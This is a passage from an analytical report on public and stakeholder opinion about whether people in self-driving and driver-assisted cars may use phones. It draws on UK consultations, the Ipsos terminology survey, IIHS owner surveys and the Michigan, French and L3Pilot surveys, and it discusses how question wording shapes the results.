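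Supporters of allowing phone use had a better argument, which was about boredom. In 2020, a minority of respondents told the Department for Transport that having something to do could reduce fatigue and help people respond to a takeover request. Thompsons Solicitors, a law firm, rejected the idea and asked who would decide which activities were interesting enough to keep a driver alert but not so engrossing that it would be hard to return to driving. It added that people who work with heavy machinery or on meat-cutting lines deal with monotony by concentrating, taking breaks and rotating tasks.

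That comparison fits supervision better than readiness. A worker at a meat-cutting machine has to watch it the whole time, but for someone who only has to be ready, staying awake may matter more than watching. The Transport Safety Research Group said the evidence so far showed that other tasks distract people, but that the law should not prevent those tasks if research found that they helped people stay aware of the traffic.

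The car industry made the fullest case for permission, but it did not ask for a general right to use a phone. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), its British trade body, wanted people in Level 3 and Level 4 cars to be allowed to do whatever the manufacturer prescribed for each system, which would often mean using only the built-in display. BMW and Bentley supported this approach.

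Burges Salmon, another law firm, objected to letting manufacturers decide what behaviour is acceptable. It thought this would be an unusual step for Britain after years of public campaigns against using phones at the wheel, and it expected such a system to need much more regulation.

Many consultees wanted specific limits, and these varied widely:

- Brian Watson, an individual respondent, would allow other activities in slow-crawling traffic and in platoons, where vehicles follow each other closely under automatic control.
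- Some respondents to the Department for Transport would rule out sleeping, using a laptop, or anything that took more than ten seconds to stop doing.
- Others set the limit at three seconds, or even at one second or less.
- Some would allow only what drivers may already do in an ordinary car, which makes present law the standard for a new kind of vehicle.

A person who needs ten seconds to finish a short message on their phone would barely meet the longest time limit and fail the others. They could put the phone down halfway through, but the limits are based on the assumption that people might not.

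Outright opponents mostly wanted a clear line between driver assistance and automated driving. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, the insurers' research centre, argued that a car which relies on a human to stay safe is only assisting the driver, who should therefore do nothing else. Direct Line Group, an insurer, feared that allowing other activities at Level 3 would blur responsibility and make these cars more dangerous than conventional ones. Volvo agreed that the line should be clear, and proposed that a system should not count as automated driving if it needs the driver to resolve a conflict on the road or cannot bring the car to a minimal-risk stop.

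A car that passed this test would remove much of these consultees' objection, so they did not oppose phones in every self-driving car. Cycling UK went further and wanted to keep "conditionally automated" cars off the market. It considered this stage the riskiest on the way to full automation, because drivers would struggle to concentrate in a car that mostly drove itself.

Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, objected on economic grounds to letting people do other things in Level 3 cars. It argued that this freedom is the main reason to pay for automation, so buyers who already had it at Level 3 would have little reason to pay considerably more for the safer equipment of a Level 4 car that felt the same on almost every trip. This concern looks less pressing now that BMW has withdrawn its Level 3 system for lack of demand, although that system worked only in slow motorway traffic.

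Not everyone would allow hand-held devices, even at Level 4. The insurers and Thatcham would let the user-in-charge use only devices connected to the vehicle, because they feared that an airbag would drive a phone, tablet or laptop into the person behind the wheel. This objection is unrelated to attention, so it would apply even with a perfect takeover system. TRL, a transport research company, thought that the limits at Level 4 should depend on how soon the human had to drive. With many hours' notice, the person could do almost anything, including sleep, as long as they acknowledged the handover in time. A more immediate handover would rule out most activities.

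### A screen that switches off

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission made firmer proposals in December 2020. Their paper *Automated Vehicles* (2020) argued that the rules on distraction and on criminal liability should change together, because the law cannot excuse people from paying attention to the driving and then convict them for failing to. Under the proposals, the user of a car legally classed as self-driving could watch a film or read email.

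This freedom depended on the takeover request. The Commissions proposed that a request should do three things:

1. cut out any use of a screen that has nothing to do with driving;
2. alert the person by sight, sound and touch;
3. leave enough time for the person to work out what is happening on the road.

A tug on the seatbelt or a vibrating seat would alert someone who was looking away and could not hear the alarm. The Commissions wanted such signals partly because about 11 million people in the United Kingdom have some hearing loss, and even profoundly deaf people can hold a driving licence.

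They did not decide how long the warning should be. The lane-keeping regulation required at least ten seconds, but the insurers and Thatcham cited three studies suggesting that drivers might need 15 to 40 seconds to become fully aware of the traffic around them. A driver can put down a phone and take the wheel well before becoming fully aware of that traffic.

Built-in screens meet the cut-out condition more easily than hand-held phones, though a phone that the car could lock might meet it too. The insurers and Thatcham had encouraged carmakers to connect more devices to the vehicle's system, and two respondents to the Department for Transport wanted any exception to cover activities on tethered devices.

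The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission also had to decide what a person absorbed in a screen should notice without a request from the car. The SMMT wanted users to stay vigilant for "extraordinary external conditions" such as a police vehicle signalling them to stop. This is hard to reconcile with its case for other activities, since a person watching a film may not see a police car approaching from behind. The Commissions had "grave reservations" about such duties. If users had to react to outside noises, the law would need to stop them from playing loud music, and people with hearing loss could not use the system. The Commissions proposed that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the human responds to nothing except a clear and timely request.

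The Commissions also challenged the objection that a Level 3 car cannot make itself safe. Several consultees had wanted a car to count as self-driving only if it could stop at the side of the road, but the Commissions doubted that this was realistic. If human drivers get into trouble on a motorway without a hard shoulder and cannot leave the road or reach a refuge, the government advises them to stay in the left-hand lane with their hazard lights on. Many respondents to the department's call for evidence still called stopping in lane dangerous.

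The Department for Transport's next consultation, launched in April 2021, dealt with the wording of the *Highway Code*. It received 59 responses, and most of those who commented on the draft wanted more detail about what people could do while the car drove itself. Some asked whether phones or tablets would be allowed, and others whether the driver had to stay in the driving seat and keep it upright. Some wanted the department to remove the phrase "you do not have to pay attention".

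The department did not ask for a vote on phone use, so these responses give no percentage for or against it. But they show that informed readers of a draft rule about attention could not tell whether it covered phones. A survey respondent who reads a sentence or two about a hypothetical car will have even less information. The government settled the point by keeping the ban on hand-held phones.

### How far the consultees represent the public

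Consultations attract people and organisations with something at stake, such as carmakers, insurers and cyclists. Individuals made up only 17% of respondents to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission in 2018–19. They were 104 of the 186 respondents to the lane-keeping call for evidence, and 18 of the 59 who commented on the *Highway Code*. A national trade association and a private citizen each count as one response in these figures.

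The respondents were not a random sample, so a margin of error would be meaningless. The rise in support from 16% in 2018–19 to 32% in 2020 does not show that opinion softened, because the 2020 question described a slower and more specific car and offered different answers, and a different mix of people answered it.

The 2018–19 consultation did produce some evidence about the wider public. Chris Tennant, an academic, reported survey data suggesting that people want to be able to retake control, and that those comfortable with autonomous driving also want to do other things on the way. These findings concern what people want for themselves, and someone who wants to text in their own car may still want the law to stop others from doing so. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled more than 2,000 of its members for the project, but the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission mentioned that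 poll in connection with speed limits.

### The Robohub polls on who may ride

In 2014 the robotics website Robohub and the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, polled readers every two weeks about autonomous cars. Several questions were about what should be allowed. The one most relevant to phones was about alcohol and drugs, because a drunk person, like someone absorbed in a screen, may be unable to take over driving.

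Robohub's *If drinking and driving, ride the car that doesn't need your input* (2014) reports that 94% of participants would let an impaired adult ride alone in a car that never needs human input, but 77% were opposed if the car sometimes needs it. The rider was the same in both cases, so the car's need for human input explains the reversal. People would probably object less to phone use in the second car, since a rider can put down a phone much faster than they can sober up.

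Participants' answers also reflected concerns other than driving. In an earlier poll, 52% were against letting children ride alone in autonomous cars, while 67% would allow unlicensed older people and 58% blind people. In *Kids with wheels*, Moon, Bassani and colleagues concluded that the car's reliability and the rider's abilities would probably affect whom society allows to ride alone. None of these riders could legally drive, so the lack of a licence cannot explain why participants treated children differently. Participants may have been thinking of a child left alone after a breakdown or at the wrong address.

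The same August poll found that 80% supported letting an empty car drive around city streets, fewer than would accept a drunk passenger in a car that never needs help. Robohub suggested that this was because a passenger gives people someone to hold responsible. The poll did not test that explanation, and the two questions differed in other ways, including the mention of city streets.

The reversal is strikingly large, but the results come from readers of a robotics website, years before most people could have ridden in such a car. Robohub gave no sample size, though the one participant it quotes is number 43.

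### Polls on changing the rules

Recent American polls about the law have focused on the companies that run driverless cars. In June 2026 the campaign group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States published a poll of people in Austin, Dallas and Houston. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*, between 80% and 83% in each city wanted companies to report every collision to the government, and between 72% and 79% supported mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. Only 36% in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered the vehicles safe.

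A national poll from April 2026 found a similar demand for rules. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 76% supported a "vision test" for driverless cars. It also reports that 74% wanted manufacturers to disclose the conditions in which their cars can operate safely and to keep the cars within those conditions. The group also reports 92% support for the vision test, but that figure excludes people who stated no position, about one in six of the sample.

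Both sponsors campaign for stricter regulation, and people can easily agree to a safeguard when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks. Neither organisation reported asking about phones, or about whether people find the present law too uncertain.

In the national poll, 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Many British consultees also opposed other activities because they distrusted the car. But support for stricter rules on cars does not show what people would let a rider do. Someone may want a vision test for the car so that riders can safely read their messages, or may distrust the car so much that they want a human watching the road as well.

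## What people believe the person in the car must do today

To judge whether someone in a self-driving car may text, people need some idea of what that person has to do. The polling firm Ipsos tested those ideas for the Department for Transport, interviewing 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 across the United Kingdom between 28 and 31 March 2025. Moss and colleagues reported the results in March 2026. Respondents came from an opt-in online panel, and Ipsos weighted their answers to match the adult population. Ipsos asked what is necessary or permitted now, not what should be allowed.

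A quarter of respondents wrongly believed that people in the UK could already buy a car that drives itself and needs no attention for at least part of the journey, and another 22% did not know. When Ipsos asked the 549 people who believed this to name a brand, 53% named Tesla, whose cars need constant supervision.

An earlier study by Thatcham Research found that just over half of UK drivers thought they could buy a "fully autonomous" car. Its question and the later one described different cars, so the results don't show that the mistake has become rarer.

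### Attention and legal responsibility

For each of five general terms for cars, respondents said whether the person in the driver's seat needs to pay no attention, some attention (being ready to take over in some situations) or full attention (because the system only helps). They also said how much legal responsibility that person has.

| Term | No attention | Some attention | Full attention | No responsibility | Some or shared responsibility | Full responsibility |
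|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | 23% | 35% | 29% | 15% | 28% | 39% |
| Car that drives itself | 13% | 43% | 31% | 9% | 32% | 42% |
| Self-driving car | 11% | 46% | 31% | 8% | 33% | 44% |
| Autonomous car | 11% | 38% | 31% | 8% | 29% | 42% |
| Car that has automated driving | 6% | 42% | 39% | 5% | 31% | 48% |

(The remaining respondents answered "don't know". "Some or shared" is the sum of two rounded figures.)

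Few people think the person in the car has nothing to do. Even when the car was called "driverless", only 23% of respondents said that no attention was needed, and 29% wanted full attention. Respondents most often wanted full attention for "a car that has automated driving", perhaps because they assumed that someone drives such a car by hand for part of the trip.

Moss and colleagues conclude that people understand attention better than legal responsibility. For a self-driving car, 57% answered the attention question correctly and 31% answered the responsibility question correctly. The size of that gap depends on the scoring. "None" and "some" counted as correct on both questions, but "shared" responsibility counted as wrong, even though having some of the responsibility seems to mean sharing it with someone else. If "shared" counted as correct, the responsibility score would rise to 41%,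 and the gap would shrink from 26 points to 16.

"Full responsibility" is also a defensible answer. Britain had no car on its official list of self-driving vehicles, so a respondent thinking of the cars on the road could reasonably say that the person in the driver's seat is responsible for everything. Moss and colleagues warn that the answers they call correct may not reflect the law.

Some people may hold the person in a self-driving car responsible without expecting them to watch constantly. The same share of respondents, 77%, expected at least some attention and assigned at least some responsibility, but 31% wanted full attention while 44% assigned full responsibility. At least 13% must therefore have assigned full responsibility without saying that full attention was necessary. However, 12% answered "don't know" on attention. If they all assigned full responsibility, the share who did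 so while saying that less than full attention was enough could be as low as about 1%. The published totals don't show how individuals combined their answers.

Another pair of questions gives better evidence. Among people who believed that a car needing no attention for part of the journey was already on sale, 45% also believed they could buy a car whose user is not responsible for how it drives. The other 55% denied this or did not know, so many people evidently don't assume that being allowed to look away removes responsibility.

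### The same answers for cars that need a driver

Ipsos then asked the same questions about named features. Full Self-Driving, Autopilot, SuperCruise and BlueCruise are driver-assistance systems, so the correct answers were now "full" attention and "full" responsibility.

Respondents gave nearly the same answers about Full Self-Driving and a self-driving car. For Full Self-Driving, 33% said the user must pay full attention and 45% said the user is fully responsible. For a self-driving car, the figures were 31% and 44%. Moss and colleagues counted full responsibility as the right answer for Full Self-Driving and the wrong one for a self-driving car. They report that people understand responsibility better than attention for driver assistance brands, and attention better than responsibility for self-driving cars. Both findings can occur if people give nearly the same answers about every car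 and choose "full" more often for responsibility than for attention.

People were no better at recognising systems that need less attention from the driver. The survey classed the Automated Lane Keeping System as automated driving, yet 42% thought it needed full attention, more than said so of Full Self-Driving. Only 23% correctly identified it as controlling steering, speed and lane position on motorways. More people (35%) thought it gave gentle steering help, which is what the similarly named Lane Keeping Assist does. When the government consulted on the Automated Lane Keeping System in 2020, members of the public who went by the name alone would have been judging a much simpler device.

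People made fewer mistakes about systems with unfamiliar names, but they also knew less about them. Only 26% underestimated the attention that BlueCruise needs, compared with 44% for Full Self-Driving, but 47% said they didn't know how much BlueCruise needs.

People who answer "some attention" may not mean that the driver can look away. Ipsos described ordinary cruise control as a system that maintains a set speed, and 25% said that it needed only some attention. These respondents had no reason to think that the car would steer or brake for itself. They may have meant, correctly, that the driver must step in when traffic slows. Questions about specific activities are therefore a better guide to whether people think the driver can stop watching.

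### Phones, screens, sleep and hands

For each of four product names, respondents said whether it was true or false that the person in the driver's seat could do each of four things while the feature was on. The table shows the percentage who answered "true", with the percentage who did not know in brackets. Ipsos treated "false" as the correct answer in every case.

| Activity | Autopilot | Co-pilot | Full Self-Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
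|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a hand-held phone | 15% (24%) | 11% (26%) | 18% (26%) | 12% (26%) |
| Watch TV on a built-in screen | 15% (29%) | 12% (27%) | 18% (27%) | 13% (26%) |
| Sleep or drink alcohol | 5% (14%) | 5% (18%) | 8% (19%) | 5% (20%) |
| Take their hands off the wheel | 35% (30%) | 22% (31%) | 32% (29%) | 22% (29%) |

In each case, a majority ruled out using a hand-held phone, from 56% for Full Self-Driving to 63% for Co-pilot. Answers about built-in screens were almost the same, although British law treats the two very differently in a listed self-driving car.

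The answers on phones probably reflect two kinds of knowledge. Some respondents will have understood that the driver must watch the road while using Autopilot. Others may know nothing about Autopilot but remember that using a phone at the wheel is illegal, and they would give the same answer about any car. If many respondents are in the second group, the figures overstate how well the public understands driver assistance.

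The wording also limits some comparisons. The statements about Autopilot used "is allowed to", while those about the other names used "can", which might refer to physical ability. So the name alone may not explain why Autopilot had the highest figure for taking hands off the wheel. Sleep and alcohol shared a single statement, so respondents could not accept one and reject the other.

Ipsos also presented a hypothetical crash in which a driver with Autopilot on looks down to answer an urgent text, a coach ahead brakes unexpectedly, and the car bumps into it. Two-thirds of respondents (66%) held the person in the car primarily responsible, and 9% chose the manufacturer. When the scenario used BlueCruise instead of Autopilot, the figures were 64% and 7%.

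Far fewer people had assigned full responsibility to the user when they knew only the feature's name (45% for Autopilot and 38% for BlueCruise). "Primarily" is weaker than "full", which explains part of the difference. The story also described a driver who was visibly doing something else, so respondents could answer without knowing what the feature does. The experiments on blame discussed later vary such details more systematically.

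### What "Supervised" changes

The share of people who were wrong about how much attention Full Self-Driving requires was 44% with or without "(Supervised)" in the name. Moss and colleagues infer that the word does not necessarily make the name clearer. But within that total, adding the word reduced the share who thought the car needed no attention at all from 12% to 4%, while the share who thought the person only had to be ready to take over rose from 32% to 39%. The share who correctly chose full attention rose only from 33% to 36%.

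When the name included the word "supervised," more people understood that the human has a job, but few of them understood that the job is to watch constantly. Many of the respondents who saw the word imagined what this report calls readiness rather than supervision. A Level 2 driver who believes this might look at a phone and expect the car to call for help in time.

The extra word had a clearer effect on beliefs about activities. Fewer people thought the person could use a hand-held phone (12%, down from 18%) or take their hands off the wheel (22%, down from 32%). The number who did not know barely changed, so the word corrected some false beliefs without helping people who had no idea.

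Even these effects may be larger in the survey than on the road. The same people rated both names, and "(Supervised)" always came after the plain version. Respondents could see that one word had changed and may have taken it as a hint, while a buyer who sees only one of the names can't make that comparison.

From 7 January 2027, companies in Britain may not use eight terms to promote vehicles that have not been authorised as self-driving, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). The list in Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* includes "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous", "automated" and "drive itself". "Full Self-Driving" contains one of these terms. "Autopilot" is not on the list, although Moss and colleagues had suggested considering it. A separate offence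 covers marketing that could confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself, and the government will rely on that offence for "robotaxi" and "AI driver".

Reserving words such as "self-driving" for cars that qualify should make people less likely to buy driver assistance thinking it is self-driving. But people won't learn from the label what they must do in such a car. In the Ipsos survey, 31% thought that a self-driving car needed full attention, and they would presumably still think so after January 2027.

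### People who say they know a lot

Of the respondents, 17% said they knew at least a fair amount about cars that can drive themselves, and 3% claimed to know a great deal. These people typically overestimated the systems. Among those who claimed a great deal of knowledge, 37% thought someone using Full Self-Driving could hold a phone, compared with 7% of those unaware of such cars. For Autopilot, the figures were 40% and 7%.

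This striking contrast rests on about 65 respondents, or 3% of the sample, so a figure of 40% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The much larger group who had driven a car with at least one assistance feature shows the same pattern more reliably. In that group, 25% thought a Full Self-Driving user could hold a phone, compared with 11% of drivers without the experience. For the supervised version, the figures were 18% and 4%. Some people in the larger group may have had little experience of automation, since the listed features included blind spot detection and lane departure warnings, which do none of the driving.

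Moss and colleagues call the overconfident group "The Confident but Mistaken". Its members were more likely than others to be:

- men
- aged 16 to 34
- graduates, or in professional and managerial households
- from minority ethnic groups
- Londoners
- holders of a driving licence
- convinced that self-driving cars were already on sale in the UK

Ipsos compared the groups one characteristic at a time, so the survey doesn't separate the effect of living in London, for example, from the effect of age. Londoners may differ from other people partly because they are younger.

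Men seem overconfident partly because they are more willing to answer. On phone use with Full Self-Driving, 21% of men were wrong and 22% did not know, compared with 15% and 29% of women. Men were no worse informed, since 57% of them answered correctly, as did 56% of women. The difference still matters for safety because drivers who are unsure may be more likely to check the manual than drivers who wrongly think they know the rule.

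Experienced drivers also seem to expect less of the human in general. They were less likely than others to say that a "self-driving car" needs full attention (31% against 37%). The survey scored this leniency as better understanding, but scored the same leniency towards Full Self-Driving as worse understanding.

### What regular users told American researchers

Few British respondents had any reason to know how Super Cruise works. An earlier American study, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023), surveyed 604 owners who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, all Level 2 systems. The survey was conducted by phone and online between January and November 2021. Mueller and Cicchino work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body.

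| Share of regular users who... | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| texted at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| texted at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| considered texting safe with the system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| considered texting safe with the system off | 2% | 3% | 2% |

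Many users were comfortable treating these Level 2 cars as self-driving, mostly in free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads. Among these users, 95% of those with Super Cruise and 75% of those with Autopilot named such roads. They had noticed that the systems work better in some places than in others, but wrongly concluded that they could treat the cars as self-driving where the systems work well.

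Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions and uses a camera to check where they are looking. Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel. Drivers may reason that if they don't have to hold the wheel, they don't have to watch the road either. But hands-free design cannot be the whole explanation, because Autopilot users were far more relaxed than ProPILOT Assist users. Autopilot users also tended to be younger and Super Cruise users older, and Mueller and colleagues say they cannot use their data to separate the effect of the system from that of its customers.

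Among these owners, 90% of Super Cruise users, 84% of Autopilot users and 62% of ProPILOT Assist users had received alerts from their car to look at the road or hold the wheel. Of the drivers who were doing something else when the alert came, about a third of those with Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist said they did such things less often afterwards, compared with 7% of those with Super Cruise.

People can be comfortable not watching the road without believing that the rules permit it. With the system off, 14% of Super Cruise users texted at least sometimes, but only 2% considered it safe, so some texted even though they thought it was dangerous. With the system on, far more texted and far more considered it safe. A survey about what is allowed would miss drivers who know the rule but have decided that it no longer applies to them because their car is so good.

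The American results are about five years old, and the cars were 2015 to 2021 models. The Ipsos survey is newer but does not update them, because it asked the general public about rules and capabilities rather than asking owners about comfort or safety. Moss and colleagues recommend that future surveys ask how often people use these features and how much they trust them.

More recent research still examines the same problems. Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on how drivers interact with Level 2 systems. The Department for Transport (2026), which commissioned the review, says the issues covered include over-reliance, reduced attention and limited awareness of drivers' responsibilities.

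### What a permission question measures

Suppose a researcher asks whether the person in a "self-driving car" should be allowed to text. If the Ipsos results are a guide, 11% of respondents will picture a car that needs no attention, 46% one that needs some, and 31% one that needs full attention. The other 12% will have no clear idea. The overall level of approval is an average across these groups, weighted by their size:

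approval = (share who picture each car) × (approval for that car), added up over all the cars.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 80% of people would allow texting if the car needed no attention, 40% if it needed some, and 5% if it needed full attention, and that 20% of those with no clear idea would allow it. (These four rates are invented.) Now change only the name of the car, using the shares that Ipsos found. For a "driverless car", approval is

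0.23 × 80% + 0.35 × 40% + 0.29 × 5% + 0.13 × 20% = 36%.

The same calculation gives 31% for a "self-driving car" and 26% for a "car that has automated driving". A newspaper could report that public tolerance of texting is 10 percentage points higher for driverless cars than for cars with automated driving, even though nobody has changed their opinion about any particular kind of car.

An apparent effect of present law, or an apparent change in opinion over time, could be an illusion for the same reason. If a question mentions traffic law, some respondents may picture the cars on the road today, all of which need a driver. Support for texting would then fall even among people who think the law should permit it in a car that needs no supervision.

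Respondents may misunderstand what the person in the car has to do even when the question describes the car clearly. Ipsos explained what adaptive cruise control does in its question, and 27% still underestimated the attention it needs. A careful survey would therefore also ask respondents, after they have answered, what they thought the person in the car had to do. Dropping everyone who got this wrong would distort the sample, because young people and people with experience of driver assistance make some of these mistakes more often than other people do. It would be better to publish the results both with and without them.

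## What people say they would do during the ride

Some people oppose banning phones in self-driving cars on principle but would feel too nervous to take their eyes off the road. Others would happily text in such a car but want a ban because they doubt that everyone else would put the phone away in time. The permission questions discussed earlier are about the rule. To learn about intentions, researchers ask people to predict their own behaviour, usually in a kind of car they have never sat in.

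### Watching a car that needs no watching

In *Public Opinion about Self-Driving Vehicles*, Schoettle and Sivak (2014) of the University of Michigan asked 3,255 adults in six countries what they would do with the extra time in a "completely self-driving vehicle (Level 4)". Each person gave one answer. The levels came from an older American scheme, in which a Level 4 car handles everything that matters for safety for the entire trip. In SAE terms, the car could be fully automated, or highly automated and operating within its limits.

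| Country | Respondents | Watch the road | Text or talk with friends or family | Would not ride | Watch the road, among those who would ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 527 | 44.0% | 5.5% | 23.0% | 57% |
| Australia | 505 | 43.4% | 7.9% | 21.2% | 55% |
| China | 610 | 36.1% | 20.8% | 3.1% | 37% |
| United States | 501 | 35.5% | 9.8% | 23.0% | 46% |
| Japan | 585 | 33.2% | 7.4% | 33.0% | 50% |
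| India | 527 | 30.7% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 33% |

Watching the road was the most common answer in every country, although nobody in such a car needs to watch it. In Britain it was eight times as common as texting or talking. More than half of respondents in Britain, Australia, Japan and the United States said they would either watch the road or refuse to ride. Schoettle and Sivak interpret this as an unwillingness to rely completely on the car.

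Including people who would refuse to ride distorts comparisons between countries. A third of Japanese respondents would not ride at all, which makes Japan seem to have fewer people who would watch the road than Britain. Half of the remaining Japanese respondents would watch. Among people who would ride, those in China and India are the least likely to say they would watch the road. Schoettle and Sivak warn that their respondents in those two countries were probably better educated and richer than the population, so the figures describe likely early buyers better than the public.

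The column on texting is a poor measure of phone use. "Talk" may include a conversation with someone in the next seat, and people who would read the news on a phone could have chosen "read". Because each person gave only one answer, anyone who would mostly watch the road but sometimes reply to a message counts as watching the road.

Not everyone who plans to watch the road plans to step in if something goes wrong. Some may watch because they enjoy the view, because reading in a moving car makes them sick, or because they are frightened and want to see what is coming. The answer respondents chose, "watch the road even though I would not be driving", fits all of these reasons. To find out how many people would supervise the car, researchers have to ask respondents what they would do if they saw something wrong.

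In Schoettle and Sivak's survey of six countries, people were generally more worried about riding in a Level 4 car than in a Level 3 car, even though only the Level 3 car would sometimes need a possibly distracted driver to take over. The share who were very concerned was higher for Level 4 in five countries, including Britain (26% against 15%) and the United States (36% against 26%), and slightly lower in India. Many respondents seem to have been more uneasy about having no part in the driving than about having to resume it at short notice. If so, people in Level 4 cars may be among the keenest to watch the road, although they have the least need to.

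### Seventy per cent in France

Souche and Laroche (2021), in *Autonomous vehicles*, found a much higher figure in France. In their April 2021 survey of an online panel of 1,100 adults, 70% named watching the road as their main activity in an autonomous vehicle. Sleeping and chatting with fellow passengers came next. The panel roughly matched the French population by sex and education but had too many people under 36.

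Before answering, respondents read a short text and watched a 20-second video that Souche and Laroche had filmed on a fast road in an electric car with a "semi-autonomous" system like those Tesla sells. Respondents who pictured themselves in that car were describing what a Level 2 driver ought to do, while those who pictured a car that needs no driver were describing what they would prefer to do. The survey can't separate the two groups, so the 70% does not show that most French people would watch the road in a robotaxi.

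Other answers suggest that reluctance was a factor. More than 80% of respondents disliked the idea of not having control, and only 48% would use an autonomous vehicle that cost about the same as an ordinary car. When asked how automated driving made them feel, they mostly chose stress, fear and apprehension.

What people would do during the ride also affects how much they would pay to shorten it, which economists try to measure. Souche and Laroche review several studies which estimate that automation would cut this amount by 30% to 40%, because people could do something useful on the way. If an hour in the car now costs a commuter €10 in lost time (an invented figure), it would cost €6 or €7 with automation. Someone who spends the hour watching the road gains much less. Three of the studies in the review found that the cost of travel time would rise, by 10% to 29%.

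### What happens when people are told they may look away

L3Pilot, a project partly funded by the European Union, tested conditionally automated (Level 3) cars on public roads and surveyed drivers alongside the trials. According to its *L3 User Acceptance Survey Results*, 27,970 car drivers in 17 countries responded in three waves between 2019 and 2021, and 57% intended to use a Level 3 car.

These drivers read a longer description than the Michigan or French respondents did. *L3Pilot Global User Acceptance Survey, First Phase Data* (Nordhoff, Beuster and colleagues, 2021) reproduces it. The drivers read that the person in the driver's seat is not driving while the system is on, that this will "allow you to engage in other activities, such as emailing or watching videos", and that the car might ask the person to resume control at any time. Just before asking about activities, the researchers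 repeated that drivers "will be allowed" to do other things.

Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues (2020), in *Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance of conditionally automated (L3) cars*, analysed the answers of 9,118 drivers in eight European countries to the L3Pilot survey. Most responded between April and June 2019. The drivers had just read, twice, that they would be free to do other activities during the ride. Asked whether they would use the time that way, 42% agreed, 27% were neutral and 31% disagreed.

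Only the 42% who agreed chose activities, up to three each. Of these drivers, 45% chose talking to fellow travellers, 44% chose surfing the internet or watching videos or television, and 42% chose observing the landscape. Fewer chose socialising with friends or family by message, phone call or social media (26%) or working (17%).

A headline that 44% of Europeans would go online or watch videos in a Level 3 car would therefore be wrong. As a share of everyone who answered the earlier question, the figure is

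0.42 × 0.44 = 0.18, or 18%.

The same calculation gives 11% for messages, calls and social media. The share of people who would ever use a phone could be higher than either figure, because respondents could choose only three activities and those who were neutral about using the time could not choose any.

L3Pilot's list of activities did not include watching the road. The nearest option, "observing the landscape", was the most popular in China, Finland, Italy and Turkey. Some people who chose it may have meant watching the traffic, and others looking at the scenery. Surfing the internet and watching videos came first in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Africa, Spain and Sweden, and talking to fellow travellers came first in France, Germany, Hungary and Russia.

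Souche and Laroche compared the activities listed in four earlier surveys and found that all four included sleeping, phone use, films or games, and reading, but only two included watching the road. One of the two that left it out was a questionnaire with about 5,000 respondents, published in 2015 by Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter of Delft University of Technology, although it did offer window gazing. Its results can show which leisure activities appeal to people, but not how many would rather watch the road.

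In another part of L3Pilot's questionnaire, drivers rated their agreement with a statement that they would monitor the car's performance "the whole time" to be sure they could take over safely. This is a much better measure of supervision than "watch the road" because it includes the purpose of watching. A person could agree both with this statement and with using the time for other activities, either because they would glance up between messages or because they didn't notice the contradiction. Researchers should therefore look at the two answers together.

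### How the question changes the answer

The three surveys differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Survey | What respondents read or saw | Was watching the road an option? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoettle and Sivak, six countries, 2014 | A car that controls all safety functions for the entire trip | Yes, one answer each | 31% to 44% would watch the road |
| Souche and Laroche, France, 2021 | A short text and a video of a Tesla-type car | Yes, as the main activity | 70% would watch the road |
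| L3Pilot, eight European countries, 2019–20 | A Level 3 car that allows email and videos but may ask the person to take over | No, but "observing the landscape" was | 42% would use the time for other activities |

The Michigan and L3Pilot surveys can classify the same person differently. A commuter who expects to spend 25 minutes of a half-hour ride watching the road and five minutes answering messages would be counted in the Michigan survey as watching the road but not as texting. In the L3Pilot survey, the same commuter would report using the time for other activities, select socialising, and not be counted as watching the road. A reader comparing the results would think they described two different drivers, one cautious and one relaxed.

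The description of the car probably also affected the answers. L3Pilot named email and videos, which gave respondents examples they might not have thought of and made those activities sound normal. The mention of a takeover request may have had the opposite effect by reminding people they could not get too absorbed. The French video showed a car on a fast road with someone in the driver's seat, which makes it easy to picture watching but hard to picture sleeping.

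However, people don't necessarily absorb what a survey tells them. After the first wave, Connected Automated Driving reported that people in Europe and the United States, unlike those in China, were not aware that they could do other things in the car, even though they had all read the description. This was partly because the question that tested their understanding combined two claims, that the driver can pursue other activities and that the driver may not sleep, and allowed only one answer, so people who accepted the first claim but doubted the second had no option that matched their view.

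Isolating the effect of the description requires a comparison within one survey. L3Pilot set up this comparison in its third wave, in 2021, by splitting respondents into two groups and telling only one what Level 3 cars can do. The activity figures above come from the first two waves, when everyone read the same text.

### Trust and giving up supervision

A person who trusts a car expects it to cope without their help. A simple way to see how trust affects watching is to suppose that people weigh the benefit of looking away against the danger. They would then keep watching as long as

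*p* × *q* × *L* > *B*,

where *p* is the chance they see of a danger that the car would miss, *q* is the chance that they could prevent the crash by stepping in, *L* is the harm the crash would do, and *B* is what the text message or film is worth to them. Trust lowers *p*. If it falls far enough, people stop watching even when the harm would be severe.

The formula also shows that trust is not the only factor. In a robotaxi without usable controls, *q* is close to zero, so a rider who distrusts the car has little practical reason to watch it. A person who watches anyway is probably anxious or interested. This may explain some of the Michigan results, although the respondents may also have imagined a car with a steering wheel they could grab.

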